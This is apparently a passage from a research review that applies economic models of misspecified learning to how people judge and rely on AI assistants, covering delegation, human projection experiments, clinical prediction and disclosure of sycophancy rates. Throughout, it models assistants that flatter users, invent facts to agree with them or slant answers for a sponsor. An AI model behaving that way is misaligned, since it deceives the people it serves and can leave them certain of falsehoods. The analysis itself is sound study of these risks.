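Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70% of the tasks that people find easy and 70% of those they find hard. The user doesn't know these rates, but she is sure that the rate on hard tasks is half the rate on easy ones. She therefore considers only pairs of the form (θ, θ/2), where θ is the rate on easy tasks. The true pair isn't among them, so her model is misspecified.

If she delegates both kinds of task equally often, her best fit is the value of θ that solves

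$$\frac{1.4}{\theta}=\frac{0.3}{1-\theta}+\frac{0.3}{2-\theta}$$

The solution is θ = 0.8, so she comes to believe that the assistant succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Both figures are wrong, and more data makes her more confident in them. A higher θ would fit the hard tasks better but the easy ones worse.

Now suppose she delegates a task only if she expects the assistant to succeed more than half the time. She expects it to succeed at only 40% of hard tasks, so she stops delegating them. All her new data then comes from easy tasks, and her estimates move towards 70% for easy tasks and 35% for hard ones. By the time she has delegated 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, the estimates are about 72% and 36%. In the long run she is right about easy tasks, and nothing she sees from then on contradicts her. If she succeeds at half of the hard tasks herself, she completes 20 fewer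 of every 100 than the assistant would.

This user was bound to drop the hard tasks, because she assumes the assistant succeeds half as often on them as on easy ones, so her estimate for them can't exceed 50%. With a lower standard, her habits could depend on which tasks she was already delegating. Suppose she delegates whenever she expects a success rate above 38%. If she has been delegating both kinds equally, she estimates a 40% success rate on hard tasks and keeps delegating both. If she has been delegating only easy tasks, she estimates 35% for hard ones and keeps delegating only easy tasks. Two users with the same assistant and the same model of it can therefore settle into different habits. A user who starts out pessimistic enough may delegate nothing, and then she gets no evidence that could change her mind.

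### How it differs from a self-confirming equilibrium

Economists had already described how people can stay wrong about things they never try. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, which are right about the results of what they actually do but may be wrong about everything else. This describes the user who delegates only easy tasks, but not the one who also delegates hard tasks, because she expects the assistant to succeed at 40% of them and keeps seeing it succeed at 70%. Her behaviour is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium, since no other belief she considers possible fits the results better overall. Esponda and Pouzo show that when a person's model is correctly specified, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

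A user who thought the two success rates were unrelated, and had never tried a hard task, could learn the truth by delegating some. The user with the misspecified model would learn much less from this. If one in ten of the tasks she delegates is hard, her long-run estimate of the success rate on hard tasks rises only from 35% to 36%, because most of the tasks she fits her model to are still easy.

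She would also see no reason to experiment, since she thinks she already knows from the easy tasks how well the assistant does the hard ones. Caring about the future doesn't change this. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a patient decision-maker's behaviour settles down, it also settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided that all her best-fitting beliefs predict the same results from what she does. By then, she expects to learn nothing new. Their result assumes that she never considers replacing her whole model with a better one.

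### Judging AI by what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that many people actually make the mistake in the delegation example. Its theory starts from how people judge one another. A person's success at a task depends on their ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. Solving a hard problem then triples the odds that a student is strong, while solving an easy one raises them by only 19%. Failing an easy problem divides those odds by four, and failing a hard one halves them.

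People then carry this reasoning over to AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call *human projection*. They represent it as a weighted average:

$$\text{perceived difficulty for AI}=\lambda\times\text{difficulty for people}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{actual difficulty for AI}$$

When λ is 0, the user judges the AI by which tasks are actually hard for it, and when λ is 1, she assumes that the tasks people find hard are the ones that are hard for the AI. If she projects human difficulty onto the AI, she will expect it to do worse on tasks that people find hard. A failure on a task that people find easy will lower her opinion of it more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard task will raise her opinion more than a success on an easy one.

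To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 each question once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a question barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

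Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance, and 222 predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person. For every additional 10% of people who got a question wrong, the predicted chance of success fell by 3.2 percentage points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for the person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

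The slope may be smaller for ChatGPT just because participants believed it was good at mathematics, rather than because they projected only partially. Among participants predicting a person's performance, the most optimistic tenth had nearly the same slope as those predicting ChatGPT's.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had answered another question correctly and could revise one of their predictions. That question's difficulty affected the revisions as the theory predicts, though less after failures than after successes. For every additional 10% of people who had got the question wrong, a success raised the prediction by about 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered it by about 0.8 points less.

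### All or nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about when to use AI. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a manager who can give easy and hard tasks either to people, whose ability he knows, or to an AI, and who projects fully (λ = 1). They prove that using the AI for only one kind of task is never a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even when that is the best policy. If the AI beats people at the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it has more ability than they do and must beat them at the easy ones too. If it does worse than people at the easy tasks, he concludes that it has less ability and stops using it. Not using the AI is always an equilibrium, because he then gets no evidence that could change his mind.

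In the delegation example, by contrast, the user could settle on delegating only the easy tasks. She compared the assistant with the same fixed standard on easy and hard tasks, whereas the manager compares it with people who also succeed less often as tasks get harder.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory by varying how human an AI seemed, on the assumption that people project more onto a humanlike one. They chose easy questions, which people got right 78% of the time, and hard ones, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI got 66% of each kind right, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard questions. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind.

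Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw it presented as a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group.

This supports the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages all-or-nothing decisions, but most participants in both groups chose partial adoption, which a fully projecting manager could never settle on. An earlier, larger sample of 309 people also over-used the black box less, but the share choosing the best policy did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which questions people found hard, so for the second sample they labelled the two kinds of question as grade school and high school level.

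Over-use also did little harm in this experiment. On the final 20 questions, the best policy would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for always using the AI and 10.1 for never using it.

### Errors that no person would make

People can project human standards onto an AI's mistakes as well as onto the difficulty of questions. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one with a human-checked answer, so when it errs, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might plausibly give the first one by mistake.

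The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the same request in two different ways. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but they disagreed less that a reasonable person could have made one of the mistakes. In the summer of 2024, 905 current or expectant parents each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers contained the more understandable mistakes for 451 parents and the stranger ones for the other 454.

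Strange errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable errors did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange errors and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 6 and 15 people.

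Both groups judged the same chatbot, and most of its answers were useful. But users who know little about a system may still be sensible to treat a strange error as a warning. Dreyfuss and Raux accept that projection could be entirely rational for people with so little information, because learning with a more flexible model might take much longer.

### Whether current models still fail in unexpected places

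ChatGPT 3.5 is more than three years old, and newer models don't all share its flat pattern. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' failures with nationwide error rates on ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. How closely the two matched depended on the model's family and capability.

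Some mismatches between what people and models find difficult are large. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of short exam answers, found that agreement among human markers on a question didn't reliably predict how well the AI's marks would match theirs.

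*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, while individual people got 90.8% of a sample of the questions right. But when those models were asked sets of four closely related questions, four times each, they got every answer right for only 85.8% of the sets on average. Nearly three quarters of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception.

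The test can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for places where people and models differ. They kept only questions that most people could answer and that at least one model had failed during development. Together, these results suggest that how hard people find a task is a better guide to what some current models can do than it was for ChatGPT 3.5, but still an unreliable one. A user who saw an assistant miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph, one of the test's tasks, would be unwise to conclude that it couldn't help her with calculus.

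### A user who is wrong about what the AI learned from

The mistakes above lead a user to give an AI too many tasks or too few. A mistake about the AI's training data can make even an accurate answer harmful. Nyberg and colleagues model a clinician whose software predicts a patient's survival from weight, without taking the treatment into account. She first treats the prediction as evidence about how well the treatment worked for earlier patients, then uses her revised view to choose a dose.

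In their main simulations, survival in months follows the equation

$$\text{survival}=12-0.1\times\text{weight}+\text{effect}\times\text{dose}+\text{other influences}$$

Each unit of the dose really adds one month, and the other influences average out to zero. The software learned from 1,000 earlier patients, whose average dose was 2 units plus an eighth of their weight. The clinician chooses between 10 and 20 units and gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months. The extra 10 units would add ten months, so the higher dose is the right choice.

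Earlier patients who weighed 80 received 12 units on average and lived for 16 months, so the software predicts about 16 months for a new patient of that weight. The clinician knows that such patients would have lived 4 months without treatment, so she credits the treatment with the other 12. If she knows that they received 12 units, she correctly infers that each unit adds a month. But if she is convinced that they received 30, she infers that each unit adds only 0.4 months. She then expects the higher dose to add only four months, so she gives the lower one, and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the software, she would have kept her original, correct belief about the treatment and given the higher dose.

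Nyberg and colleagues varied one belief at a time, leaving the clinician's average expectations about everything else correct.

| What she is wrong about | What happens when she uses the software |
|---|---|
| Doses that earlier patients received | She misjudges the treatment and may choose the wrong dose |
| Other influences on survival | The same, but only if her error is very large |
| Effect of the treatment | The prediction corrects her, and her patients do better |
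| Weights of earlier patients | No harm if the software's formula has the right form, but possible harm if it doesn't |

She can't use one prediction to work out separately how large the doses were, how well they worked and what else affected survival. If the prediction surprises her, she mostly revises whichever belief she holds least firmly. In these simulations, that is her belief about the treatment's effect, which is much less certain than her beliefs about doses and other influences. The revision moves her towards the truth when those other beliefs are right, but when one of them is wrong, she mistakes the effect of that error for evidence that the treatment works better or worse than she thought.

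The result in the last row depends on the form of the software's formula. If the formula has the right form, its prediction for someone who weighs 80 reflects how long people of that weight lived, regardless of how many lighter or heavier patients were in the data. Nyberg and colleagues also tested software whose formula had to predict zero survival at zero weight. This restriction changes the slope of the fitted line by an amount that depends on the weights in the data, so a clinician who is wrong about those weights misreads the prediction.

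Better predictions would not solve the problem. Even perfect software would only predict how long patients live under the treatments doctors used in the past, and the clinician needs to know what would happen under a different treatment. More careful reasoning wouldn't help either, since she already reasons perfectly.

The clinician's model is not misspecified in the strict sense, because it gives some probability, however small, to every average dose. More evidence could therefore help her, but Nyberg and colleagues simulate only one prediction. Under their equations, a second patient who weighed 100 would get a prediction of 16.5 months, because heavier patients had received higher doses. If the clinician thought that each unit added only 0.4 months, she would have expected 15. The gap would give her a reason to doubt her view of the treatment, whereas the user who delegates only easy tasks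 never gets such a reason.

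## Which mistakes do lasting harm, and whether the user would notice

The mistakes described so far differ in how far from the truth they leave the user and in whether she could ever detect them from her own data. The table lists one typical mistake from each of the seven cases. The informed user's model is correct, so the table replaces her with the user who judges sources by whether they agree with her.

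| What the user believes | What the assistant does | Where her belief ends | Error | Do her data contradict her model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is impartial | Flatters her, inventing facts if necessary | Certain of the truth or the falsehood, if flattery exceeds 1/6 of answers | Complete | Usually |
| Its facts are a fair sample | Picks true facts that suit her | The same, above 5/12 with two facts to choose from | Complete | Usually, but faintly |
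| Its examples come from the world | Draws them from her guess | Certain of one hypothesis, with odds set by her prior | Complete | Never, if she looks only at the examples |
| Her own reasoning is unbiased | Leans the way she does | Trusts like-minded sources too much | Bounded | Not in the main example |
| She knows how slanted it is | Slants its estimates more or less than that | Certain of a number that is off by the difference | Bounded | Not if she always leans the same way |
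| Every answer is fresh evidence | Repeats one judgement | Certain of that judgement | Complete if the judgement is wrong | Yes, the answers agree too often |
| It is half as good at hard tasks as at easy ones | Does both equally well | Underrates it on hard tasks | Bounded | Not once she delegates only easy tasks |

The last column describes the evidence she has, whether or not she examines it. Suppose half the answers are flattery and she is sure of a falsehood. Then only 30% of reports support the truth, although she expects 40%. After about 100 reports, that gap is twice its standard error. If the assistant has to choose between two true facts, even constant flattery lowers the share supporting the truth only to 36%, and it takes about 600 reports before the gap is twice its standard error.

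The gap disappears when a third of the answers are flattery. A user who is sure that the true claim is false then hears support for it exactly 40% of the time, as she would from an impartial assistant if the claim really were false.

### What makes an error last

Random errors do much less lasting harm than errors in a consistent direction. Even a naive user eventually learns the truth from an assistant if half of its reports are coin tosses. If that half instead always opposed a true claim, only 30% of all reports would support the claim, and she would become certain that it was false.

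Random errors are harmless in the long run only if they are independent from one answer to the next. An assistant that repeats a single judgement may have no slant, but any random error in that judgement recurs in every answer, so it never averages out.

A flatterer is easier to catch than an assistant that favours a sponsor, because the flatterer's selection depends on the user's opinion. At a flattery rate of one third, the doubter who hears 40% support could voice the opposite view and would then hear 73%. If a sponsor's assistant instead opposes a true claim in a third of its answers, she hears 40% support whatever she says. An impartial assistant would give the same reports if the claim were false, so she could not tell the two cases apart however many questions she asked.

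When what a user observes depends on what she does, as with the user who delegates only easy tasks, she could correct her mistake by acting differently. But the mistake gives her no reason to do so.

### Whether small mistakes do small harm

Flattery below the threshold does no permanent harm, and slightly misjudging the slant leaves only a small error. In these two cases, a nearly correct model of the assistant seems good enough. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), shows that nearly correct models can fail badly when people learn from one another.

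In their model, each person gets one private clue about the state of the world and then repeatedly observes what randomly chosen others do. What people do depends on their tastes as well as their beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary across the population, they all learn the truth. But for any conclusion, some arbitrarily small mistake about how tastes vary leaves everyone certain of that conclusion, whatever the truth is.

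One of their examples involves fake product recommendations. Suppose that 10% of honest people would recommend a product they believed to be the worst possible, 50% would recommend an average one, and 90% the best possible. Five percent of the population always recommend the product because someone pays them to, but everyone thinks only 4% do. The product is average, and everyone correctly believes this at first.

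In the first round, 52.5% of people recommend it. If only 4% of people were fakes, 50.5% of honest people would be recommending it, so everyone concludes that the product is slightly better than average. Honest people then recommend it slightly more often, which again exceeds what everyone expected. In a simplified version of the model, where people rely on a large sample from the latest round, everyone is convinced after about 150 rounds that the product is the best possible. If it were really the worst possible, they would reach the same conclusion after about 210 rounds.

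By then, they expect 90.4% of people to recommend it and see 90.5%. They would need about 340,000 recommendations for that gap to reach two standard errors. Frick and colleagues show that in many other cases the gap disappears in the long run.

The same mistake about fakes would have almost no consequences for someone who read only reviews by people who had each tested the product. She would conclude that 50.5% of honest people recommend it, and further reviews would not change her estimate. Her evidence still depends on how good the product is, whereas in the population, recommendations come to depend only on what people already believe. Frick and colleagues describe this as learning that has become "decoupled" from the truth.

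*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) has a more reassuring result. In its main setting, people act one after another, and each sees a private signal and all earlier choices. They may overreact to evidence, favour one side or misunderstand other people's biases, but they almost surely learn the truth if all their models are close enough to correct.

The contrast comes mainly from two assumptions in Bohren and Hauser's model. The question has only two possible answers, and some action is always more common when one answer is true than when the other is, whatever people currently believe. The second assumption can hold if some people always act on their own information, because their actions keep bringing in outside evidence.

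The product example shows how much such people help. If one in ten honest people has tested the product and ignores everyone else, beliefs settle where 55% of honest people would recommend it, close to the correct 50%. If only one in a hundred has tested it, the figure is 76%.

Having only two possible answers also helps in the model of Frick and colleagues. Suppose the product can only be good, so that 70% of honest people recommend it, or bad, so that 30% do. If it is good and everyone believes so, they see 71.5% recommend it instead of the 71.2% they expected, but they would expect 32.8% if it were bad, so nobody changes their mind. This protection can disappear when everyone observes the same public record of actions.

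A person asking an assistant about a yes-or-no claim is usually closer to Bohren and Hauser's case, because she keeps getting facts from the world through the assistant's impartial answers. But those facts have to be informative. If each one supports a true claim only 51% of the time, flattery in 2% of answers is enough to make certainty in a false claim stable.

Frick and colleagues point out that a tiny mistake can mislead even someone learning alone if she stops looking for evidence once she is confident. She then no longer observes anything related to the truth, so her beliefs stop depending on it. This could happen to a user who pays for each search, or who loses interest once a question seems settled.

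An assistant that learns mainly from its users' opinions is closer to the fragile case. The truth then affects its answers only through what users already believe, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues studied. Well-informed users could help, but only if they understood the others' mistakes precisely. In Frick and colleagues' model, even a small group can keep everyone else close to the truth if its members know both the true distribution of tastes and how many others are mistaken. If they are even slightly wrong about how many are mistaken, everyone can end up certain of the same falsehood.

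Some small mistakes are useful. *Learning about informativeness* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) finds that people who slightly underrate the quality of others' information may do better than people who judge it correctly, because the expected number of them who choose wrongly is finite.

### How to test whether a false belief is stable

A false belief is stable if the evidence it produces pushes the user back towards it whenever she drifts away. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, test this by calculating the learner's average surprise. For a naive user estimating a number, the surprise at belief *x* is

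$$g(x)=(\text{average answer she gets when she believes }x)-x$$

Her estimate tends to rise when *g*(*x*) is positive and fall when it is negative. A belief can last only if *g*(*x*) is zero there, positive just below it and negative just above it, so that her estimate tends to return after a small move in either direction. Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs always settle at such a point in their model, where states and actions vary continuously.

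Suppose a user should invest $520, and an assistant's estimates average that amount. The assistant adds $60 to its estimate if she currently favours more than $500 and subtracts $60 if she favours less, and she takes its answers at face value. If she starts at $550 or $600, the answers average $580, so her belief moves to $580 and stays there. If she starts at $480, the answers average $460, and she settles there instead. A belief of $500 is unstable, because even a tiny change in either direction leads the assistant's answers to move her further from it.

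If the right amount were $600, someone who believed $480 would get answers averaging $540. Those would move her past $500, where the assistant starts adding to its estimates, and she would settle at $660. This assistant can keep her on the wrong side of $500 only if its slant is larger than the distance from $500 to the right amount. Its answers jump at $500, unlike those in the theorem, but the reasoning is the same.

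For yes-or-no questions, Bohren and Hauser show that it is enough to check whether certainty in each answer is stable. Suppose a user is certain of a falsehood and 20% of the assistant's answers are flattery, so that 48% of the answers support the truth. She expects 40% if her belief is right and 60% if it is wrong. The divergence of 48% from 40% is 0.013, and its divergence from 60% is 0.029. The falsehood therefore fits better, and her certainty is stable. With 10% flattery, 54% of the answers support the truth, which then fits better, so her certainty can't last.

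Passing this test means only that she might end up with the false belief. At 20% flattery, about 5% of users who start from even odds end up with it. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii) gives general conditions under which beliefs reach a given point from every starting belief, or only from some.

### Whether she would change her model

Much of this theory assumes, as Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge, that people never consider that their model might be wrong. A more realistic user might keep one model until another explained her experience much better. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies someone who does this with a Bayes factor, which here compares two models of the assistant instead of two answers to her question. She switches from "impartial" to "flattering" when

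$$\frac{P(\text{answers so far}\mid\text{flattering})}{P(\text{answers so far}\mid\text{impartial})}>\alpha$$

where α is a threshold above 1. Until then, she keeps interpreting every answer as impartial.

As with the informed user, flattery is easier to detect if she voices both views. The table shows roughly how many reports she needs on average for a Bayes factor of 100, assuming that the claim is true, that the assistant can invent facts, and that the rival model has the right flattery rate.

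| Share of answers that are flattery | She voices both views equally often | She always voices doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 214 | 350 |
| 33.3% | 77 | never |
| 50% | 33 | 213 |
| 80% | 12 | 24 |

A naive user tends to settle on one view, and evidence against her model of the assistant then builds up more slowly. She is therefore most likely to find out that the assistant flatters her while she is still undecided, when she has the least to correct.

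If she did switch models, her view of the claim could reverse. Suppose half the answers are flattery and she has voiced doubt 213 times. On the impartial model, her odds on the falsehood are about 10¹⁵ to 1. On the flattering model, the same answers make the truth about 400 times as likely as the falsehood. She could therefore lose a firm belief almost at once, without learning anything new about the subject. But this requires knowing the flattery rate. The informed user doesn't know it, and stays 60% sure of the falsehood after answers like these.

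### Which wrong models survive

A user is least likely to abandon a wrong model when its predictions exactly match the data she sees. Ba proves that a model can survive comparison with any single rival, including the true model, if and only if the user's behaviour can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium under it. Her initial belief must also be strong enough, because otherwise some rival could always displace the model before she reached that equilibrium.

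The user who delegates only easy tasks fits this description, since the assistant succeeds at them as often as she expects. The user whose examples come from her own guesses also fits it. Both users can keep their wrong models over a correct one, even with unlimited data.

By the same reasoning, excessive pessimism can be harder to correct than excessive optimism. In one of Ba's examples, very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never find out that they are wrong, while very optimistic ones trade and gradually learn. Similarly, a user who overrates an assistant keeps using it and sees its failures, if she can recognise them, while a user who is too pessimistic to delegate anything never sees how it performs.

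Considering more models doesn't always help. With no limit on the number of rivals, one may fit the data better than the true model by chance, so a user could give up a correct model. According to Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, a simple, firmly held wrong model can also be more durable than a complicated correct one.

In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), each generation learns from the previous one's results. A few people adopt a broader model, which spreads if it leads them to better decisions. Self-confirming equilibria again persist whichever broader model those people adopt, because a broader model can't explain the existing data any better.

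A broader model that explains the data better may still fail to spread, because it can lead to worse decisions. In the case of the flattered user, suppose the claim is true and half the answers are flattery. She might decide that the assistant knows nothing and just agrees with her three times in four. Whichever view she has settled on, this model's divergence from the data is at most a third of the "impartial" model's. But if she believes it, she should ignore everything the assistant says about the claim. Starting from even odds, she would be right half the time if she had to choose, whereas 69% of naive users end up certain of the truth. Her caution would serve her better only if a wrong decision did much more harm than a right one did good.

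Fudenberg and Lanzani also find that people with a new model can help others without doing better themselves. If they try something different, their results may persuade everyone else to do the same, but only if the others already thought it was as good as what they were doing. Wrong beliefs are more likely to last in closed groups whose members all want the same things, because such groups produce less varied data. People who use an assistant for many purposes and share their results should therefore discover its weaknesses sooner than people who all ask it similar questions.

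### When users give up on a useful source

Users can also abandon a correct model. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) studies a seller who announces how a product test works and then sends its results to one buyer after another. The announcement is true, but buyers also consider the possibility that the test tells them nothing. They can learn which is right only by buying, because they don't find out how good the product is otherwise.

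Suppose the test works like the prosecutor's investigation, so that half of the products it recommends are good, compared with 30% if the recommendations were worthless. Each disappointing purchase multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of "worthless" by 1.4, and each good one multiplies it by 0.6. If buyers switch to believing the test is worthless when the factor exceeds 2, three bad purchases in a row will convince them, and the first three will all be bad one time in eight. Buyers then stop buying, so they get no more evidence and never trust the test again.

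A test that revealed every product's quality would avoid this, because buyers would never see a result that favoured "worthless". Ko shows that a patient seller may therefore prefer full disclosure, even though a vaguer test sells more in the short run. But if the sender wants people to take an action whose results reveal nothing, the sender never loses their trust by using the vaguer test. An assistant that talks people out of things, such as applying for a job, might likewise keep their trust, because they never learn what would have happened.

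Ko also describes related work by Ba and colleagues (2025), in which the receiver is unsure whether the sender is biased. The receiver compares the correct model, in which the sender discloses selectively, with a wrong one, in which the sender discloses everything. The biased sender tries to make the receiver settle on the wrong model, as an assistant with a sponsor would with its user.

### Acting cautiously without a better model

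A user may suspect that all her models are wrong without having a better one. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, notes that consumers increasingly rely on automated recommendations and don't consider the specific algorithm behind them. In the paper's theory, such a person judges an action by how badly it could turn out if her model were somewhat wrong. For a model that predicts outcomes with distribution *q*, the value of an action with payoff *u* is

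$$\min_p\left\{E_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

The user looks for the distribution *p* that makes the action look worst, but a penalty stops her from considering distributions too far from *q*. The larger λ is, the more she worries. If she has several models, she averages this value over them.

Suppose that, under her model, she gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 20 otherwise if she follows a chatbot's advice. If she isn't concerned that the model is wrong, the advice is worth 0.79 and she follows it. With λ = 0.05, it is worth 0.63 and she still follows it. With λ = 0.2, she acts as though the chance of loss were 40%, so the advice is worth −1.5 and she doesn't follow it.

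Lanzani makes λ depend on how well a person's models have explained what she has seen. A lenient person blames too many surprises on chance, and if her behaviour settles, it ends in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if she had no doubts. A demanding person treats early surprises as seriously as persistent ones and ends up preparing for the worst. Someone in between judges surprises as a careful statistician would. If her models are wrong, she still does at least as well in the long run as the safest action guarantees. If they are right, her caution does her no long-run harm beyond the usual risk of never trying something better.

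Her behaviour may never settle. She might use an assistant for routine tasks, find that it performs as expected and start trusting it with important ones. If its answers on those surprised her, she would go back to routine tasks, where her confidence would grow again. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in which a central bank alternates between conservative and aggressive monetary policy.

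Some evidence suggests that people act less confidently than their stated beliefs imply. Lanzani cites research on income tax in which about 40% of people held beliefs that fitted an oversimplified tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. Such caution would protect a user only while her model fit her experience badly. When the assistant's examples come from her own guesses, they fit her model perfectly, so her caution would fade as she became certain of something false.

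## What an assistant would have to disclose for users to learn the truth

The most direct way to correct a user's wrong model of an assistant is to give her the right one. If the assistant announced its whole selection rule and she believed it, she would interpret every answer correctly. But she would learn the truth only if the answers still carried some information about what is true.

### Learning under a known rule

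In the running example, let the claim be true and let every answer be an attempt to please her (π = 1). One measure of what she learns is the average amount that each answer adds to her log-odds on the truth. If a supporting report has probability *s* when the claim is true and *t* when it is false, that amount is

$$s\ln\frac{s}{t}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-t}$$

An impartial assistant has *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.4, so it adds 0.081 per answer. An assistant that can invent facts always agrees with the user, so *s* and *t* are equal and it adds nothing. If she understands this assistant perfectly, she learns only that she should ignore it.

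She learns more from an assistant that has to choose between two true facts than from the impartial one. If she has stated the false view, the assistant's answer supports the true claim only when both facts do. This happens 36% of the time when the claim is true and would happen 16% of the time if it were false, so each answer adds 0.118. If she has stated the true view, the answer supports the claim when either fact does. The chances are then 84% and 64%, and each answer adds 0.099.

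As before, when the assistant contradicts her, she can infer that neither fact supported her view. When it agrees, she can infer only that at least one did, which is weak evidence. With two facts, the assistant contradicts her often enough to make up for this, but with ten it almost never does.

| Assistant whose rule she knows | Added per answer when she voices the false view | Added per answer when she voices the true view |
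|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Always flatters, choosing from 2 true facts | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Always flatters, choosing from 3 | 0.124 | 0.088 |
| Always flatters, choosing from 5 | 0.092 | 0.049 |
| Always flatters, choosing from 10 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Flatters in half its answers, inventing freely | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Always flatters, inventing freely | 0 | 0 |

Full disclosure removes the risk of permanent false certainty in every row of the table, and the user eventually learns the truth in every row except the last, where she stays at her prior. But disclosure doesn't restore the information lost through selection. When the assistant has ten facts to choose from, even a user who knows its selection rule needs several hundred answers to become 99% sure of the truth, compared with 60 from an impartial assistant.

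### What weaker disclosures would tell her

Developers probably couldn't publish a complete selection rule, because the rule comes out of training and nobody wrote it down. They could publish something less complete, or change what the assistant sees or reports. The next table compares such measures for a user who gives a true claim even odds at the start and always voices doubt about it. Her assistant can invent facts, and half its answers are flattery unless the measure changes that.

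| Measure | Reports supporting the truth | Long-run belief | Average number of answers to reach 99% on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and she assumes it is impartial | 30% | certain of the falsehood | – |
| A general warning | 30% | 60% sure of the falsehood | – |
| A published sycophancy rate of 20%, which is too low | 30% | certain of the falsehood | – |
| A published rate of 50%, which is correct | 30% | certain of the truth | about 170 |
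| The assistant can't see her opinion and guesses it at random | 55% | certain of the truth | 120 |
| It reports one fact at random | 60% | certain of the truth | 60 |
| It reports both its facts | 60% | certain of the truth | 30 |

The last three rows require nothing of the user, since she learns the truth even if she still assumes that the assistant is impartial.

A general warning about flattery leads the user to assign it some probability, so her model is no longer misspecified. But what she hears could still come from either a true claim with a lot of flattery or a false claim with less. If the assistant can invent things, a doubter can't tell these apart whenever she hears support less than 40% of the time. If it has to choose between two true facts, she hears support 36% to 60% of the time when the claim is true and 16% to 40% when it is false, so only rates between 36% and 40% are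 ambiguous. In the long run, a warning therefore helps much more when the assistant can't make things up. Within 100 rounds, however, the informed users simulated by Chandra and colleagues did worse with the truthful assistant, because its flattery takes longer to detect. If the assistant can choose among ten true facts instead of two, nearly all of the ambiguity returns.

A published rate lets a doubter learn the truth if it is close enough to the real rate in her conversation. If she believes the rate is 20%, she still learns the truth when the real rate is as high as about 34%. Rates can differ between topics by more than this margin. If Anthropic's figures for Claude were rates per answer rather than per conversation, a doubter who relied on the 9% average would learn the truth only on topics where the real rate was below about 24%. She would reach false conclusions on relationships (25%)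 and spirituality (38%).

The sycophancy rate also has to exclude rational changes of answer. Researchers often measure sycophancy by stating an opinion to a model and counting how often it changes its answer. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the stated opinion may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. Counting only the changes that make an answer wrong requires a known right answer, so it doesn't work for uncertain questions. If rational changes inflate the rate, a user who subtracts all of it will over-correct. A measured rate can still be informative about influence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice brought people's choices together less on tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive.

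Reporting every relevant fact would be better still, but the user would have to believe that nothing was missing. In the model of Dai and colleagues, whether she believes this depends on what the sender could gain by hiding more. In their example, the sender wants the receiver to take the boldest of three actions. She does so if she thinks the chance that the state is good is above two thirds, and takes a middle action if she thinks it is between one third and two thirds. A report that leaves her thinking the chance is one half isn't credible, because the sender could have run another test in private and shown her the result only if it was good. But a report that leaves her at three quarters is credible, because more good news would not change her action.

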